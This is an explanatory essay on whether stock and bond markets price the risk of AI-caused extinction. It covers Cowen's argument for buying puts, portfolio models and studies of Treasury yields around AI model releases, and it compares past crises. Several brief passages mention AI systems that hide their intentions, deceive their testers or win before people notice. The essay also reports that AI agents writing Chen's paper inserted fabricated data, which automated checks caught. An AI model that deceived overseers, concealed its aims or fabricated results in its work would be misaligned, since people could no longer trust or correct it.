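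Strange Loop Canon points out that a rich pessimist could ask a bank to design a better bet, such as an "AI Collapse Linked Note". Banks would write one for a client with a few million dollars, but they would charge a lot for it, and the note would be only as safe as the bank that had to pay in a collapse.

### Will there be a frightening period?

Chivers replies that a short position would lose money in a boom and be useless after extinction. That is a sound answer to someone who wants him to go net short, but it is less convincing against buying the puts, which would cost him little in a boom. To reject the puts for the same reasons, he would also have to think that a market crash is very unlikely, whether people survive it or it comes before extinction.

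In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the interest-rate argument of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish by imagining a bond trader who finds the case for AI doom plausible. The trader does nothing, because he would die before anyone could pay him if the case is right, and would look foolish and lose his job if it is wrong. The shrewdest traders in the story take a holiday a week before they expect the end, to be with their families. When the week passes, they return to work feeling silly, and everyone dies three weeks later.

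Yudkowsky argues that traders make money by moving a price to where it will settle once everybody agrees on what happened. After a pandemic starts, people come to agree that there is one, and whoever bet on it early collects. After extinction, nobody is left to agree on what happened. A market forecast that people in 2030 won't agree that AI has killed them would therefore be correct whether or not humanity survives.

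The argument works better for interest rates than for puts. Bond prices respond fully to fear of extinction only if huge numbers of savers change their plans, but a frightened minority might be enough to make share prices fall steeply, even if its fear is unjustified. Yudkowsky accepts that people can sometimes profit from a complacent market when the reaction is easy to predict, and he gives a rise in the price of puts as an example. His disagreement with Cowen must therefore be about whether investors will become frightened, and whether that will happen early enough.

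The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a good deal of weight to cases where disaster comes without warning. In a 2023 reply to an earlier essay by Cowen, he described AI systems that win before people know there is a battle, and safety methods that work until the moment they matter most. But he thinks most futures with AI far more capable than people are bad whatever the details, so his pessimism doesn't rest on these cases, and some of the bad futures could include years of visible trouble. An essay on the blog Strange Loop Canon starts out doubting Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky but ends up agreeing with them that if nobody can tell how or when the end will come, no bet on it is available. It also criticizes belief in such an ending as unfalsifiable.

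Cowen finds it absurd that the world could end without warning, though he admits the idea is logically consistent. When a critic told him that AI systems will already control all infrastructure by the time any humans worry about a takeover, he replied in Marginal Revolution that the critic is a human who is worried now. If the critic can see the danger, Cowen argued, other people, including some who own shares, will surely notice it as cyber incidents and other troubles pile up. In his 2024 post, he argued that pessimists who say markets won't fall in advance are predicting that twenty more years of events and arguments will persuade no more investors, and he asked why, in that case, the pessimists are so persuaded themselves.

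It is fair to ask why someone who fears AI isn't betting on a market fall if they expect a decade of worsening accidents and no reaction from investors. The question is weaker against someone who thinks a capable AI would hide its intentions, because that theory predicts that the evidence will stay ambiguous. That person has no reason to expect warning signs to convince investors, though it should bother them if other experts have checked their reasoning and disagree.

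Persuading people that AI is dangerous also may not lower share prices. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone usually thinks it will be extremely powerful too, and may want to own shares in AI companies. Cowen says in Marginal Revolution that his advice requires only that the end of the world be bad for prices at some point, once people see it coming. That is a demanding requirement, since in the earlier model even tripling the hazard of sudden extinction lowers the share price by only 19%. A put with a strike 30% below the market would still be out of the money, although its owner could probably sell it for more than she paid. Visible damage or harsh regulation is more likely to cause the crash she needs.

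Cowen also answers objections passed on by Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast about doing good effectively. One is that nobody knows which shares AI would hurt. Cowen responds that a danger that doesn't show up across the market can't be very systemic. But AI could harm people widely without harming shareholders. If AI companies take over most of the economy and employ hardly anyone, the index may do very well, in which case puts on it would expire worthless every year.

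### Reasons to own AI shares instead

The worried people who recommended Nvidia also suggested other bets on a rising market. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, recalls a suggestion to take a job at Anthropic for the stock. He also knows people who are very worried about AI safety and recommend buying large amounts of far-out call options on index funds, which pay if the price rises above a set level. Yglesias separates their claim that AI will become transformative from their claim that this might lead to extinction. The chance of extinction matters enormously for policy, but the first claim matters more to an ordinary investor, whether that chance is 5% or 85%. On this view, an AI pessimist takes the opposite financial position from someone like Kotlikoff, who expects a crash.

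Cowen does not think pessimists' purchases of AI shares support their view. In Marginal Revolution, he says that a person can buy shares for mistaken reasons and still earn the normal return for the risk. He is right that a profit on Nvidia is no evidence of danger, since an optimist would have predicted it too. Yglesias concedes that it is a little embarrassing for the pessimists that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism. Still, if they expect a boom first, shorting AI shares would be inconsistent with their beliefs, while buying them is not.

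The mathematics of portfolios gives a similar answer. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reposts a model from the blog Model Thinking in which an investor divides her money between a safe bond, an AI share and another share. In the standard version with only one share, the fraction of her wealth she should hold in it is

(μ − r) / (ησ²)

where μ is the share's expected return, r the interest rate on the bond, σ the amount by which the share's return typically varies and η her dislike of risk. With μ = 7%, r = 3%, σ = 20% and η = 2, she should hold half her wealth in the share. The chance of extinction appears nowhere in the formula, because extinction makes the bond just as worthless as the share. She should go short only if μ is less than r, that is, if she expects shares to do worse than bonds while she is alive to own them.

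Fear of extinction does change how much she should spend. In the simplest case, with η = 1, she spends a fraction of her wealth each year equal to her impatience plus the yearly chance of extinction. If her impatience is 2% and the chance of extinction is 2.2%, her yearly spending rises from 2% of her wealth to 4.2%. The effect is smaller if she dislikes risk more. The model has no frightening period, so it can't settle the argument with Cowen about puts, but it does show that a high estimate of the chance of doom is not by itself a reason to sell shares.

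*Hedging the Singularity*, by the Federal Reserve economist Andrew Chen, goes further and gives worried investors a reason to hold more AI shares than other people. Its "singularity" is a sudden leap in what AI can do. In the main example, the leap raises the economy's total consumption by 50% but halves the share that goes to ordinary households, so they consume 25% less. Most of the gains go to founders and early investors, whose stakes the public can't buy. Households can still buy shares in listed AI companies, whose dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends grow by 20%. Given the model's assumed risk aversion, an extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to these households as before. AI shares therefore pay most when their owners most need the money, so people bid up their price.

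The risk of extinction makes this insurance less valuable, because nobody would be left to collect the payout. The prices below are multiples of a year's dividends and assume a 1% yearly chance of a singularity.

| Chance that a singularity causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 23.2 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

In the bottom row, the yearly chance of extinction is only 0.2%, yet AI shares are 23% cheaper than in the top row. Most of that drop occurs because the chance of a singularity is fixed, so each extinction replaces a future in which the household would have survived, poorer, with a valuable AI dividend. Savers discounting the future explains little of it. Someone who fears losing her job therefore has more reason to own AI shares than someone who fears that everyone will die. If the model is right,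 part of the high price of AI companies comes from fear, so that price is a poor sign that investors are unworried.

AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from Chen's outline, and he describes their work in a preface. They put fabricated data in the opening chart of early drafts, which automated checks caught. He also says that the result about households wanting to block AI is incorrect as stated, though it holds if extinction is left out. The Nasdaq has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015. The paper calls this consistent with the model but cautions that the Nasdaq includes many companies with little connection to AI, that the S&P 500 includes many AI companies, and that faster earnings growth explains part of the gap. The model shows how fear could raise the price of AI shares, but leaves open whether it has.

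### What a pessimist's refusal reveals

Cowen's best argument that pessimists don't quite believe in the danger is that he has never heard one promise to study finance and look for a workable short, or plan to ask an AI for help once it is clever enough. Yet many of them belong to the effective altruism movement, whose members teach themselves about subjects such as mosquito nets and asteroid risk until they can often out-argue the experts. They also like thinking in probabilities, and many are fans of prediction markets. In 2026 he also guessed at a motive, suggesting that large but mundane harms, such as $100 billion in extra cyber costs, would undermine a more dramatic fear that holds the group together. He admits that he doesn't generally like psychoanalysing people's opinions.

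Refusing to buy puts is weak evidence that a pessimist is insincere if most sincere pessimists would refuse too. Most people have never bought an option, and these puts probably lose money on average even for someone who gives extinction a 20% chance. As a guess, suppose that 95 out of 100 sincere pessimists own no puts, along with 99 out of 100 people who only claim to be worried. The likelihood ratio in favor of insincerity is then 99/95, or about 1.04. If Cowen was 70% sure that a particular pessimist meant what she said, he should lower that to 69% on learning that she owns no puts, or raise it to 92% on learning that she owns some, though rather less if she might have bought them for fear of a bubble.

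The refusal would be stronger evidence of insincerity in some people than in others. One example would be a man who predicts that AI will cause a market crash within two years, trades options regularly, has plenty of savings and owns no puts. If half of the sincere people in his position would have bought puts, but only one in ten of the insincere, then someone who was 70% confident that he was sincere should now be about 56% confident. A better explanation than insincerity might be that he believes AI is dangerous but is less sure that it will cause a crash.

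Pessimists can also act on their beliefs without trading shares. Some leave good careers to work on AI safety, some save less for retirement, and Yudkowsky made a bet in which Caplan paid him in advance. These choices cost more than a few thousand dollars of puts, and they make sense even if the world ends without a market crash. We have more reason to doubt someone who professes great fear but changes nothing in her life than someone who has only turned down Cowen's puts.

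Doubts about a pessimist's sincerity are only weak evidence about AI. Many doctors kept smoking after they had read the research on lung cancer, and the research was still right. A refusal to bet would be evidence about the danger itself if the person refusing had private information, as an AI researcher might, and would have traded on it if it were alarming. But a researcher who expected sudden extinction would have almost no reason to buy a put, so a refusal is evidence only about dangers that people would survive.

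## What bond yields have done around AI model releases

Pessimists' portfolios are weak evidence of how dangerous AI is, but bond prices combine the views of many people who have no stake in the debate over AI risk. If a new AI model changes what investors expect of the next few decades, long-term yields should move around its release. Andrews and Farboodi looked for such movements around 30 release dates, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

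Under the interest-rate formula, yields should rise if a release makes investors expect either explosive growth or extinction, but they fell. Economists have proposed several explanations, some in which investors became gloomier about growth and others in which they became more hopeful.

### Measuring the change

The releases came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose models ranked most consistently near the top of Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. Andrews and Farboodi counted only major updates to each company's main series. GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on the same day in March 2023, so the 31 releases fall on 30 dates, 16 of them in 2025.

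The study measured the change in yields over windows of 15 and 30 trading days (about three and six weeks) on either side of each release date. The windows start before the release because news of a model can spread early. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

Wide windows include other news, and they overlap. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the period contained only about 820, so the average day falls in more than two windows. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that divides each day's change in yields among all the releases whose windows include that day. It assumes that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up.

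Around AI model releases, Treasury yields fell on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, and yields were still lower six weeks after it. A fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in twenty years by about 2%. Yields on inflation-protected Treasury bonds (TIPS) fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

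### Could the fall be a coincidence?

Yields often move that much for reasons unrelated to AI. The 10-year real yield rose almost three times as far in ten days of November 2026. Andrews and Farboodi needed to know how often 30 arbitrary dates would show a similar average fall.

In the paper's permutation test, a computer picks 5,000 sets of fake release dates at random, each with the same number of dates in each calendar year as the real set, and calculates the change in yields around them. If very few of the fake sets show a fall as large as the real one, the real fall is unlikely to be a coincidence. The test assumes that the real dates are as good as random within each year, but they may not be, since a company might rush out a model because a competitor has just released one.

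The time-shift test allows for such clusters. It keeps the real release dates and slides the whole record of yields up to 199 trading days earlier or later, recalculating the change each time. If releases lower yields, the fall should be larger with the real alignment than with nearly all the shifted ones. The test assumes that yields behave similarly throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after each release, so it leaves out the eight dates after 7 July 2025.

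The main results cover twelve series, seven maturities of ordinary Treasuries and five of TIPS. Testing twelve unrelated series at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. Andrews and Farboodi corrected for this by comparing the largest movement in any series around releases with the largest around the fake dates. The table gives the corrected p-values. Each is the chance of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect and the test's assumptions held. The "faster" and "slower" groups are explained below.

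| Releases | Test | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| "Faster" | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| "Faster" | Time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| "Slower" | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| "Slower" | Time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence that yields fall around AI releases in general is suggestive but not firm. For all releases together, only one of the four results passes the 5% threshold. Combining the two windows by doubling the smaller p-value gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test. Andrews and Farboodi prefer the longer window, but its results are weaker, which would be expected if it included more unrelated news. The first version of the study already used the shorter window, so they didn't add it later to get a stronger result.

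### Faster and slower progress

The results are stronger for releases that surprised forecasters. On Metaculus, a website where people forecast events without betting money, users predict when the first general AI system will be publicly known. To count, the system must pass a demanding version of the Turing test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved closer to the present around the time of 17 of the 30 releases, which Andrews and Farboodi call "faster". It moved further away around the other 13, which they call "slower".

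Yields fell clearly only around the faster releases. Over the shorter window, they also tended to fall more when a release brought the expected date of general AI further forward. The rank correlation between the change in the forecast date and the change in the 10-year TIPS yield was 0.61. Over the longer window it was 0.22, which could easily be chance.

If good news about AI progress lowers yields, bad news should raise them, yet yields hardly moved around the slower releases, possibly because those releases weren't bad news. On another Metaculus question, the forecast probability that human-level AI will exist before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points around the slower releases and 1.3 points around the faster ones. Nearly all of these increases came in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast had passed 95% by autumn 2023 and had little room to rise further.

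With only 17 dates, a few odd weeks could produce the whole pattern. Silicon Valley Bank, for instance, collapsed four days before GPT-4 came out. Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis, dropping one date at a time, and got similar results. Dropping some combinations of two or three dates made the fall in yields statistically insignificant but didn't reverse it. The fall also appeared in each of three separate periods. For long maturities, it remained significant when they drew the fake dates from Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, economic announcements or Treasury auctions.

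Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price responded clearly to either kind of release. Shareholders may still have noticed the news, since opposing effects can cancel out in a share price, but anyone watching only the stock market would have missed whatever happened in bonds.

### A test for extinction fear

Fear of extinction raises yields, so a fall in yields could mean that investors became less afraid. Andrews and Farboodi found a way to test whether this explains the whole fall, using an ordinary Treasury and a TIPS that each make a single payment on the same date.

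Let q be the chance that money will be worthless on that date, because everyone is dead or because goods are so abundant that nobody needs to pay for them. M is zero in those futures, so each bond's price is

(1 − q) × (average of M × Y over the futures where money still matters)

Dividing one price by the other cancels 1 − q. The ratio therefore can't change if q is the only thing that has changed.

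Suppose the Treasury costs 64 cents, the TIPS costs 80 cents and both pay in ten years. If the chance of extinction before then drops from 10% to 9%, both prices rise by 1.1%, to 64.7 and 80.9 cents, and the Treasury still costs 80% as much as the TIPS. Both yields fall by about 0.11 percentage points, roughly what happened around an average AI release.

In the data, the ratio rose, meaning that Treasuries gained value relative to TIPS. The rise was marginally significant at maturities of nine years and more, and the evidence grew stronger with maturity. Andrews and Farboodi say they "strongly reject" the idea that only q had changed. That wording is a little too confident, because they tested each maturity separately and used the 30-day window, in which the fall in yields isn't significant after correction.

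The test also can't rule out that a change in q caused all of the fall in real yields. If investors come to expect less inflation, Treasuries gain relative to TIPS whatever has happened to q. In the example, suppose the drop in extinction risk lifts both prices by 1.1% and lower expected inflation lifts the Treasury by another 1%. The ratio rises because something besides q changed, but the entire rise in the price of the TIPS still came from reduced fear of extinction.

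### Less growth or less risk

Andrews and Farboodi also used a simple model to work out how much investors' beliefs would have to change to produce the fall. The model treats all investors as one person who owns a share of the whole economy. Because AI may take time to affect growth, they looked at the real rates investors could lock in today for lending that starts in ten years. The average release lowered these rates by about 0.098 percentage points compared with other dates.

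In the formula r = ρ + δ + σg, a fall of that size must come from δ or g if people's impatience, ρ, stays the same. Here δ is the yearly chance of any extreme outcome that makes money worthless, whether ruin or abundance. With σ = 2, there are two limiting cases:

- Expected growth falls by 0.049 points a year, since 2 × 0.049 = 0.098.
- The yearly chance of ruin or abundance falls by 0.098 points.

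A mixture of explanations is also possible. Greater uncertainty about long-run growth could lower yields too, but in this model it would lower them more for longer loans, and the data show no such pattern.

These changes are implausibly large when added up over 30 releases. Expected growth would have dropped by 1.47 points, for example from 2% a year to about 0.5%. Alternatively, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have dropped by 2.93 points. Since a chance can't fall below zero, investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.93%, or 26% over a decade. But the 30-year real yield was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, so by the formula, δ could have been 2.93% only if investors also expected the economy to shrink. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), the first version of the study, gave an even larger estimate of 0.132 points for each release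 in 2023 and 2024.

Either the fall in yields around releases is partly chance, or the model leaves out something important. Andrews and Farboodi accept that the model's assumptions are implausible and discuss three alternatives. In all three, yields can fall while investors expect AI to speed up growth.

### Who gains from AI

In the 2026 paper by Caleb Maresca whose abstract Marginal Revolution posted, AI shifts wealth toward people who own shares and other risky assets, whereas the simple model assumes that everyone shares in growth. The households that set the price of safe bonds may expect to consume less, because they own few such assets or because their labour loses value. A future dollar then matters more to them, so they save more and safe yields fall.

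In effect, g in the interest-rate formula becomes the consumption growth these households expect for themselves. However fast the economy grew, with σ = 1 and ρ = 1% they would accept a real rate of 3% if they expected their consumption to grow by 2% a year, and 1.5% if they expected 0.5%. In Maresca's main calculation, growth rises from 2% to 11%, the safe rate falls to near zero, and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%.

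In Maresca's 2025 model, where households compete to own the automated economy, rates rise instead, because bonds give their holders no control of AI labour and must pay more to attract buyers. The two models imply opposite movements in interest rates, although AI enriches the owners of capital in both. The release data fit the later model better, but a proper test would also need data on what households expect to earn or consume.

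Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, reaches lower rates by another route, a savings glut. AI does work that people used to do, and the income goes to its owners, who save a larger part of their money as they get richer. In his model the long-run interest rate is

ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth and θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. With ρ = 4% and θW = 1, the rate is 2%. If their wealth doubles, it falls to 1.3%. Workers' wages rise as well, so nobody has to expect a poorer future for rates to fall.

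But in Caballero's model, rates rise during the investment boom that leads to this richer economy, and the extra saving pushes them down only after enough AI capital is in place. He regards the fall in long-term yields around releases as consistent with this long-run result. Short-term yields fit the model less well, because a boom in progress should push them up, yet real yields on TIPS fell most at short maturities around faster releases, over the longer window.

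### Safer government debt

The explanations so far treat Treasuries as free of risk. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth makes them safer. Tax revenue grows slightly faster than the economy because people move into higher tax brackets. Spending responds much less, since the number of pensioners doesn't depend on productivity. They use Congressional Budget Office estimates, in which productivity growth that is 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade reduces revenue by $572 billion but mandatory spending, such as pensions and health care, by only $43 billion.

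They calculate that if growth were 0.1 percentage points a year faster, the value of federal debt, now about $32 trillion, would rise by $1.3 trillion. If markets priced this in fully, ordinary Treasury yields would fall by about 0.7 points. The 10-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen-day windows around 17 AI releases. By their calculation, investors would have had to raise their growth forecasts by only about 0.01 points per release to produce that fall. In the simple model, they would have had to cut their forecasts by 0.049 points to produce a similar one. The same fall in yields can therefore mean that investors have become slightly more optimistic about growth or much less optimistic.

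If Treasuries became safer, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi checked the prices of credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, and found no strong pattern. They also compared Treasury yields with corporate bond yields. The gap should widen if only the government's debt becomes safer, but it narrowed by a small, insignificant amount around faster releases.

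This counts against the idea that fear of default explains the fall, but Kung and colleagues' argument could still hold. They expect better public finances to lower yields mainly through lower inflation, a smaller premium for holding long-term bonds and a greater willingness to pay for safe assets. Default insurance prices might not reflect any of these. Lower expected inflation would also explain why Treasuries gained relative to TIPS. Their account depends on Congress keeping the extra revenue rather than giving it away, as it did with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

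### Releases and the longer trend

Real yields can fall around AI releases and still rise over a longer period, as they have since 2022. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the large bond investor PIMCO, tracks the real rate for five-year loans that start in five years. From January 2023, that rate fell by about one percentage point in total on 43 days with significant AI releases, an average of 0.023 points per day. It rose by about two points in total on other days, leaving it about one point higher overall.

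Borrowing to build data centres probably accounts for some of the rise in yields on other days. Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) quotes an investor who put spending on AI at $750 billion to $850 billion a year. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) says the borrowing raises Treasury yields most when AI companies' bonds compete directly with Treasuries. Since late 2025, buyers have demanded higher yields on many of those bonds, making them look less like Treasuries.

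Good news about AI should encourage more such borrowing and so raise yields around releases, but yields fell. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) also predicts a rise. Its model, fitted to the AI industry's spending, implies long-term growth of about 7% a year and a safe rate only half a percentage point higher than before. If the model is right, investors could expect very fast growth without much effect on yields, because the riskiness of that growth makes safe bonds more attractive.

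### Open and closed models

All four companies in the main sample keep the weights of their flagship models private. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Other developers, such as Meta and DeepSeek, publish theirs, so anyone can download, modify and run the models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) compared 24 closed releases with 23 open ones, using windows of 15 trading days.

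| Bond | After closed releases | After open releases |
|---|---|---|
| 30-year Treasury yield | down 0.13 to 0.18 points | up 0.11 to 0.15 points |
| 30-year TIPS yield | down 0.07 to 0.10 points | up 0.07 to 0.09 points |

Taken together, open and closed releases had an effect close to zero. The fall in yields after closed releases and the difference between closed and open releases held up in most of his tests, but the rise after open releases was harder to distinguish from the general trend. He found no consistent difference between strong and weak models, or between Chinese and other open models.

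He also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought Metaculus forecasts forward and releases that pushed them back, which counts against Andrews and Farboodi's finding. But his sample of releases differs from theirs, and mixing open and closed models could hide a difference if forecasts and yields are related in opposite ways for each. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fell around faster releases, but the result was less statistically significant.

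Some people who worry about AI consider open models especially dangerous, because users can remove their safeguards and nobody can recall them. If bond traders agreed, they would see a higher chance of catastrophe after an open release, and yields would rise. But yields would also rise if open models spread the gains from AI to more households, or if they led more companies to borrow and build their own systems. Björkegren doesn't choose between these explanations, and he acknowledges that open and closed releases may have coincided with different economic news.

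None of the other explanations predicts this contrast without an extra assumption. Maresca's model could account for it if closed releases enrich a few shareholders while open ones help everybody. Safer government debt is harder to reconcile with the contrast, since an open model that raises growth should also increase tax revenue.

### What the falls imply about danger

Marginal Revolution posted the 2025 abstract of Andrews and Farboodi's "Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?" with the answer "No". In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors may take the possibility seriously, because prices with no direct connection to AI move when it advances. The second reading fits the evidence on faster releases better, though Björkegren's results make it less certain. Even if it is right, investors can take transformative AI seriously without thinking it dangerous.

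If the average release had made bond investors more afraid of extinction, something else would have had to lower yields by more than that fear raised them. Suppose each release added 0.05 points to the yearly chance of extinction that investors assumed. For yields to end up 0.1 points lower, extra saving or safer public debt would have had to lower them by 0.15 points. Over 30 releases, the assumed yearly chance would rise by 1.5 points, which amounts to a 36% chance of extinction within thirty years. Yields alone can't rule this out, but they provide no evidence for it. The falls are modest evidence that bond investors did not become much more afraid of extinction between 2022 and 2025.

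Fear of a disaster that people survive would lower yields. In the earlier example with an ordinary year, a slump and a boom, moving only 0.11 percentage points of probability from the ordinary year to the slump cuts the real rate by 0.1 points. So growing fear of a survivable AI disaster could explain the fall in yields. But that fear should also lower share prices and make corporate bonds lose value relative to Treasuries, and neither clearly happened around the faster releases. Fear of permanently losing human control while the economy grows wouldn't show up in yields, because bondholders would price that outcome like any other boom.

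These results concern what investors believe, so they are evidence about the danger itself only to the extent that investors can recognise danger in a new model. The study wasn't designed to test whether they can. Andrews and Farboodi sorted releases by whether they made general AI seem closer, which matters for both growth and extinction, but not by what people learned about safety. Their data would classify a model that was more capable than expected as "faster" whether it was also easier to control, which could reduce the danger, or deceived its testers, which could increase it.

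## How markets behaved around past catastrophes and recent AI scares

Investors can price a danger only if they recognise it, and the bond data around model releases don't show whether they can. Past disasters offer a partial test. How much we can learn from each one depends on what traders could have known beforehand, and on whether prices moved because of the danger itself, the response people expected or ordinary business losses.

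### Finding the culprit after Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger exploded on the morning of 28 January 1986. By the close of trading, shares in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had fallen about 12%, while those of the shuttle's three other main listed contractors were down only around 3%, according to Davy's *Investment Lessons from the Challenger Disaster*. No public comment that day named Thiokol, and an official panel took months to blame the seals in its boosters. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, conclude that trading seemingly singled out the right firm straight away, although they couldn't identify the informed traders who had moved the price.

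A discussion on the academic blog Crooked Timber, *Crowds and market caps* (2005), suggested that Thiokol's shares may have fallen further simply because the company depended more on the shuttle. If the shuttle's share of profits was four times as large at Thiokol as at its competitors, a long grounding could by itself produce losses of 12% for Thiokol and 3% for the others. The journalist James Surowiecki, who had used the case in a book, replied that this might explain part of the gap, but that Thiokol also made airbags, salt and chemicals. *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency* found that losses spread only to contractors that earned more than 5% of their revenue from NASA. So investors did respond to dependence on NASA, whether or not they also suspected the boosters.

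In either case, investors were pricing the consequences of an accident that had already happened. Thiokol engineers had argued against the launch the night before, but nobody could have learned of their fears from the share price. Even if every shareholder had known that the launch had a 1% chance of failing and costing the company 12% of its value, the shares would have been only 0.12% cheaper.

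### Covid and the frightening period

China locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020. The S&P 500 index of large American companies still closed at a record high on 19 February, then fell 34% by 23 March. The lockdown had been front-page news, so investors knew about the outbreak. They may have expected China to contain COVID-19, as it had contained SARS in 2003.

The index hit its low on the day the Federal Reserve promised to buy as many government bonds as necessary and, for the first time, to buy corporate bonds. Daily American deaths kept rising until April. By 18 August, when the index set a new record, the disease had killed about 170,000 Americans. From late March onwards, share prices followed government support for companies much more closely than the danger to life.

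This is the best recent example of the frightening period that Cowen expects before an AI catastrophe. Investors noticed late, but early enough for an owner of puts to collect. The index closed more than 30% below its February peak on only two days, so someone who had bought puts with a strike 30% below the peak would have done best to sell them during the panic, when all such contracts were expensive, rather than wait for a further fall.

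### Bond investors in July 1914

The historian Niall Ferguson (2020) writes in *1914 and 2020* that the first phase of the pandemic had more or less the same consequences as the opening months of the First World War. But stock exchanges stayed open in 2020, whereas they had closed in 1914.

Investors before 1914 knew how a great war would affect them. Ferguson (2005), in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*, quotes editors of *The Economist* who thought it obvious that governments would have to borrow heavily and that interest rates would rise. Bondholders could also expect to survive the war, so the objections about extinction don't apply here. Ferguson (2008) nevertheless concludes in *Earning from History?* that the war caught investors off guard.

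An assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914. The financial press didn't raise the possibility of war until 22 July, according to an account of Ferguson's work on History News Network. Investors closer to the trouble reacted sooner, and the Vienna stock market crashed on 13 July. Fabius Maximus' *Lessons from WWI about "markets" ability to see the future* (2014), a blog post that draws on Ferguson, reports that American railway and industrial shares fell 15% in the month after the assassination, while investors in most assets elsewhere stayed calm. That month includes Austria's ultimatum to Serbia on 23 July, so the fall isn't evidence that Americans saw the war coming early.

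London's bond investors had also become harder to alarm. In the published version of his bond-market paper, Ferguson (2006) found that political events moved bond prices in London much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880. He considers several reasons, including the spread of the gold standard and changes in government finances, but none explains why investors there were so slow to recognise the danger in 1914.

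The bondholders may have made a reasonable bet and lost. Europe had come through several crises without a general war. If investors expected such a war to cut bond prices by 30% and gave it a 5% chance, bonds would have been only 1.5% cheaper than otherwise. One war isn't enough to show that 5% was too low. But their estimate of the chance of war apparently stayed low for more than three weeks after the assassination, which is harder to defend.

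By early August so many people wanted to sell that exchanges around the world closed, and London's stayed shut until the end of the year. This is a problem for Cowen's plan to sell puts when worry is high. Anyone who had bet correctly on a fall but was still holding out for a better price when the exchange closed had to wait months to collect.

### Companies in target cities

On the evening of 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The S&P 500 fell 2.7% the next day and more than made up the loss the day after. Canadian and Mexican shares fell too, and Burdekin and Siklos (2022) found that a given rise in uncertainty had a similar effect in all three countries.

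The fall in share prices during the Cuban missile crisis looks small given the danger. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even. If investors had put it at one in three and expected a war to halve the value of American shares, prices should have dropped by about 17%. But investors hadn't heard his estimate, and he may have been too gloomy.

In a doctoral thesis at the University of Chicago, Finer gets around some of this uncertainty by comparing companies with each other. Companies headquartered in areas that security experts and the public considered likelier targets had lower returns during the crisis. News that affected every company equally can't explain that difference, so it is good evidence that investors priced the physical danger, including a kind of destruction no American company had ever experienced. Surveys from the time help explain why. Investors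 generally believed that the United States could recover from a nuclear war, so it made sense to own a company in a safer place. But according to Finer's model, the market as a whole fell less than those surveys implied it should have.

An investor in 1962 could sell shares in a company in a target city and buy shares in one elsewhere. No equivalent trade exists for sudden extinction, because it would leave no company better off than another.

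### Saving and the fear of nuclear war

If people who fear extinction save less, interest rates should rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used studies of people who had learned something about their own life expectancy to support the idea that such fear reduces saving. The economist Joel Slemrod had looked for the same effect in whole countries during the Cold War.

*Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1982) found that Americans saved considerably less when the threat seemed greater, though Slemrod didn't consider his tests conclusive. His later paper, *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared twenty rich countries between 1981 and 1984, using Gallup surveys that asked people how likely they thought a world war was. A 10% increase in the fraction of the population that thought war likely was associated with a private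 saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower.

That effect is almost too large to believe. If another 10% of the population, with average incomes, became frightened and nobody else changed their behaviour, each newly frightened person would have to cut their saving by 41% of their income, which is more than most households save. Countries where many people expected war probably differed in other ways that also reduced saving, and with a sample of only twenty, it is hard to separate those effects from the effect of expecting war.

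Evidence on individuals avoids that difficulty. Russett and Slemrod's *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, even after allowing for demographic, economic and psychological differences. But general gloominess that the survey didn't capture might still make a person both fear war and see little point in saving.

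People who fear an ordinary recession should save more, but people who feared nuclear war saved less, presumably because they expected the war to destroy their savings or kill them. Many people evidently thought nuclear war would be more like extinction than a recession, though investors in 1962 who expected the country to recover thought the opposite.

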